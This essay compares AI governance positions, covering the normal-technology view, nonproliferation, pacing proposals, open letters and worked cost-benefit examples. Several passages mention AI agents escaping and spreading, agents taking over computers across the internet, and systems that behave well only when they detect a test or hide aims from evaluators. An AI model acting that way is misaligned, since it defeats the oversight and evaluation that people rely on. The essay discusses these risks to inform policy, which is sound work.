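- preparing directly for harm, with early-warning systems, accident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI against cyberattacks
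- spreading AI widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of this would help whatever AI turns out to be. The exception is spreading AI widely, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still spread it, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

They also want governments to find out more, because researchers know little about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public record of failures, draws on news reports, so it misses harms that no journalist covered. Governments could require companies to report how people use their systems and what goes wrong, and could pay researchers who disagree to run studies together.

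Rules should depend on the task an AI system performs rather than the industry that uses it. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" would regulate software that reads scanned forms as strictly as software that refuses claims. The developer of a general model also cannot foresee how every hospital or bank will use it, so some duties should fall on the organisations that use it.

Good rules can also speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online trade, and the number of registered drones rose rapidly after regulators set clear requirements in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest similar rules for AI, along with training, open government data and a more reliable electricity grid. They also warn against haste, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

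They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce them. Power would be concentrated in fewer companies, and only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

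Dependence on a few models also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, malicious programs called worms could attack huge numbers of computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows. Suppose 100 hospitals all use one AI model with a 10% chance of a serious failure each year. One year in ten, on average, all 100 are affected at once. If the hospitals instead split equally among five models with the same risk, and the failures are independent, the average number of hospitals affected each year is still ten. The chance that all 100 are affected in the same year falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one model fails rises to 41%.

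That exchange is good if each failure stays contained, but bad if a single failure can harm everybody, as it might if a capable agent escaped and spread. People who favour nonproliferation are usually thinking of failures that could harm everybody, while Narayanan and Kapoor are usually thinking of contained ones.

This dispute has become most practical in the debate over open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting them. Three days later, the company published its own position. It warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never called for a ban.

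### A tool that improves suddenly

If AI arrived suddenly but remained a tool, there would be no time to write rules industry by industry. Its owners would still decide what it did, so the main dangers would be misuse, by them or by someone who stole it, and harm to the people whose work it replaced.

Income support is one measure that would have to be in place before AI replaced many workers, because employment figures might give little warning. There was almost no warning in the number of working horses before they were replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger safety nets in any case, and a government could design payments that rise automatically when employment falls, without a new law.

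Defences against misuse would matter just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to be able to absorb shocks such as a sudden rise in what attackers can do or the theft of a powerful model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model finds a flaw in hospital software, hospitals need 60 days to repair it, and rival developers are 90 days behind. If hospitals get the model's findings at once, they finish the repair 30 days before rivals' models could find the flaw. But if thieves take the model after 20 days, hospitals are exposed for the remaining 40 days of the repair.

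So there is a case for slowing releases even if AI never becomes more than a tool. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a delay is a mild, temporary form of nonproliferation. It fits with resilience if defenders use the time to prepare and the restriction ends when they have finished.

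Permanent restrictions would be more dangerous here than in any other case. If only one company or government had a suddenly powerful tool, it could use that tool to keep everyone else from getting one.

### A species that arrives gradually

The danger here is the one Hendrycks describes, in which people hand more and more work to AI in small steps. They would need to stay able to take the work back, by training staff who can still do it and by practising without AI, as pilots practise landing without an autopilot.

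In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) put human control at the centre of preparation. They argue that humanity can have the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives. In their view, this requires enough stability between rival countries, and that stability in turn depends on people keeping control.

People would also need outside inspection early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the same kind of access as its own employees. Banks already work with government supervisors in this way. The evaluators would check how a company trains its systems as well as how the finished systems behave, because a system might behave well only when it detects a test.

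Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI promised to match it. Both companies have let evaluators in, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has yet given them full employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

A gradual arrival would leave time to learn how to give AI systems safe goals, which researchers learn best by studying capable systems. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when there was little to study because models could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Today's models can do both, and he believes even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

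People might still waste the time they have to prepare. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a law takes five years to pass and a danger becomes obvious three years before it arrives, legislators have to start two years before it is obvious. This is why the AI Futures Project criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for setting aside some risks as speculative and for arguing that people should not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate.

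### A species that arrives suddenly

If AI is more like a new species, people could learn almost nothing as they go, because the first clear proof of danger might come only when they lose control. Supporters of this view therefore want limits that take effect before anyone has that proof.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The 1,224 people who had signed by the next day warned that automated research might speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not call for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both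 endorsed the letter, although by a rough count only about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed it.

The signatories turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version with invented payoffs, two companies get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. A promise to slow down doesn't help unless each can check that the other is keeping it. With good verification, if one company started to race, its rival would find out and race too, and the first would soon lose its advantage.

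Nate Soares, who predicted the "sharp left turn", thought the letter was far too soft. He pointed out that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and said companies should slow down now, because AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. Besides proposing evaluators, he called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and for their governments to then seek an agreement with China. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s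 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Later in September, however, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press described it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

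Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out what a law should contain, as detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Leading companies would have to assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, and regulators could block a model they judged too dangerous. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would also stop any model that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no specific levels.

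Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter, at 14 days, though Amodei says it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 people into safety work. Diario TI adds that Amodei calls these steps experiments, which the company could drop. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing their most advanced models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

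The length of the wait matters most if AI starts improving itself quickly. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each generation of AI with the help of the last. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 16%, while a 90-day wait doubles it. If better AI cut the work to 10 days, the company could produce about 36 generations a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Even if the work took almost no time, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year.

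Critics doubt that any of this is enough. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI objects that even Amodei's longer waiting periods would let progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that regulators, who cannot reliably tell which models are dangerous, would end up giving official approval to companies that carry on as before.

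Some want a ban instead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter against building superintelligence in late 2025. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. But a national ban would not bind other countries, and the tools to verify an international one do not yet exist. The July letter asked for those tools to be built.

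### When is restriction worth its cost?

An example with invented numbers can separate the disagreements. Suppose that restricting AI development costs society 10 if AI is a normal technology, because useful products arrive late. If AI is not normal, restriction saves 100, after its costs. If *p* is the chance that AI is not normal, restriction is worthwhile when:

100*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 10/110, or about 9%. Someone who thinks AI is very probably normal could therefore still support restriction.

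The case for restricting AI is weaker if restriction adds risks of its own, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Restriction could concentrate power, making it more harmful if AI is a normal technology, and create a single point of failure, making it less protective if AI is not.

| Assumption | Cost if AI is normal | Saving if it is not | Restriction pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction only delays products | 10 | 100 | 9% |
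| It also concentrates power | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| It concentrates power and often fails to prevent disaster | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| It concentrates power and makes disaster worse | 30 | −20 | Never |

Two people who agree completely about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about restriction, because one of them expects it to backfire.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI disasters have no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. If reasonable estimates of *p* run from 1% to 50%, the result in the example ranges from a loss of about 9 to a gain of 45.

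Without a probability, people could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, this rule favours restriction, which would at worst lose 10, while doing nothing could miss a saving of 100. But the rule would also favour restrictions against any large enough imagined danger, however unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They add that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

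The government could also prepare to restrict AI without yet doing so, as the July letter proposed. Suppose preparation costs 1, and the government then restricts AI only if it sees signs of danger. If AI is normal, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. If it is not, there is a 70% chance that the signs come in time. This policy then costs an average of 2 if AI is normal and saves an average of 69 if it is not. It is the best choice when *p* is between about 3% and 21%. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it to restrict AI at once.

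If AI changed so suddenly that the signs came in time in only 20% of the dangerous cases, the saving would fall to 19, and preparing and waiting would not be the best choice at any probability. So people who agree on everything else may still favor different policies if they expect AI to change at different speeds, because waiting for evidence makes sense only if it will arrive before it is too late. Nobody can calculate the real figures, but this example shows which beliefs would have to change for someone to favor a different policy.

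### Measures that both camps accept

In November 2025, the two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

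Both sides agree that nobody has yet solved the problem of training AI to behave as people want, and that tests often miss it when the training fails. People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. For now, no AI system should have independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

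They would also require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures and accept regular independent audits, including during training. They want protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and enough technical experts in government to follow what the companies are doing. Both sides think the spread of useful AI products is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use them. They also agree that rapid, secret AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous, so the public should learn about capabilities and accidents quickly.

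Both camps could largely support the risk assessments and embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposed law, which closely resemble what the joint essay recommends. They would dispute the compulsory wait before AI can help build its successor and the power to stop models at a certain level of capability, both of which go beyond the essay's recommendations.

The agreement also weakens as AI gets more capable. *AI 2027* accepts that the other forms of control Narayanan and Kapoor favour would help with weaker systems, but expects them to fail against superhuman ones.

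### Signs that should change policy

Both sides of the joint essay expect AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, their term for AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Most of what happens before then will fit both views. High test scores, for instance, are weak evidence for either view, because both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests by about 2027 or 2028.

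Narayanan and Kapoor have stated what would refute them. If anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, they say, their view has failed or is no longer useful. But that sign would come too late for most preparation, so earlier ones are needed. The following would be reasons to move towards limits on development:

- AI research keeps speeding up even when a company's staff and supply of chips stay the same.
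- Agents trained mostly in the laboratory take over unfamiliar jobs without a long period of trial and error at work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that only feedback from the real world can produce such ability.
- Agents carry an aim from one task to the next, or hide it from evaluators.
- Agents become reliable enough for work in which nobody checks the result. Both sides thought it quite possible that AI would still sometimes fail to book a flight at the end of 2029.

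The opposite findings would be reasons to relax limits and concentrate on spreading the benefits. For example, research might speed up for a while and then slow again as human judgement and experiments became the bottleneck. Agents might keep making unpredictable mistakes, and evaluators might find year after year that ordinary access controls work.

Better measures would help. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video-game design, instead of exam questions. When researchers introduced it in late 2025, the best agent could fully automate only 2.5% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety. If agents could automate most of them within a few years, that would be much stronger evidence against the normal-technology view than another perfect exam score, though it would not show how fast firms were adopting AI.

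The joint essay predicted that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. In September 2026, Alberto listed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, among the signs that AI was advancing too quickly. This does not settle the matter, because mathematics is easier to check than laboratory science, but progress in mathematics has come sooner than either side seemed to expect. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also suggests, though less clearly, that AI is advancing faster than expected.

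Governments could decide in advance how to respond to such signs. For example, a law could at first require developers to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The wait would rise to 90 days if evaluators found that AI's own contribution had doubled the pace of research for six months, and the requirement would lapse if they found no such effect for two years. These figures are only illustrations, but people who disagree about the future could negotiate the actual numbers now, before either side knows which of its predictions will come true.
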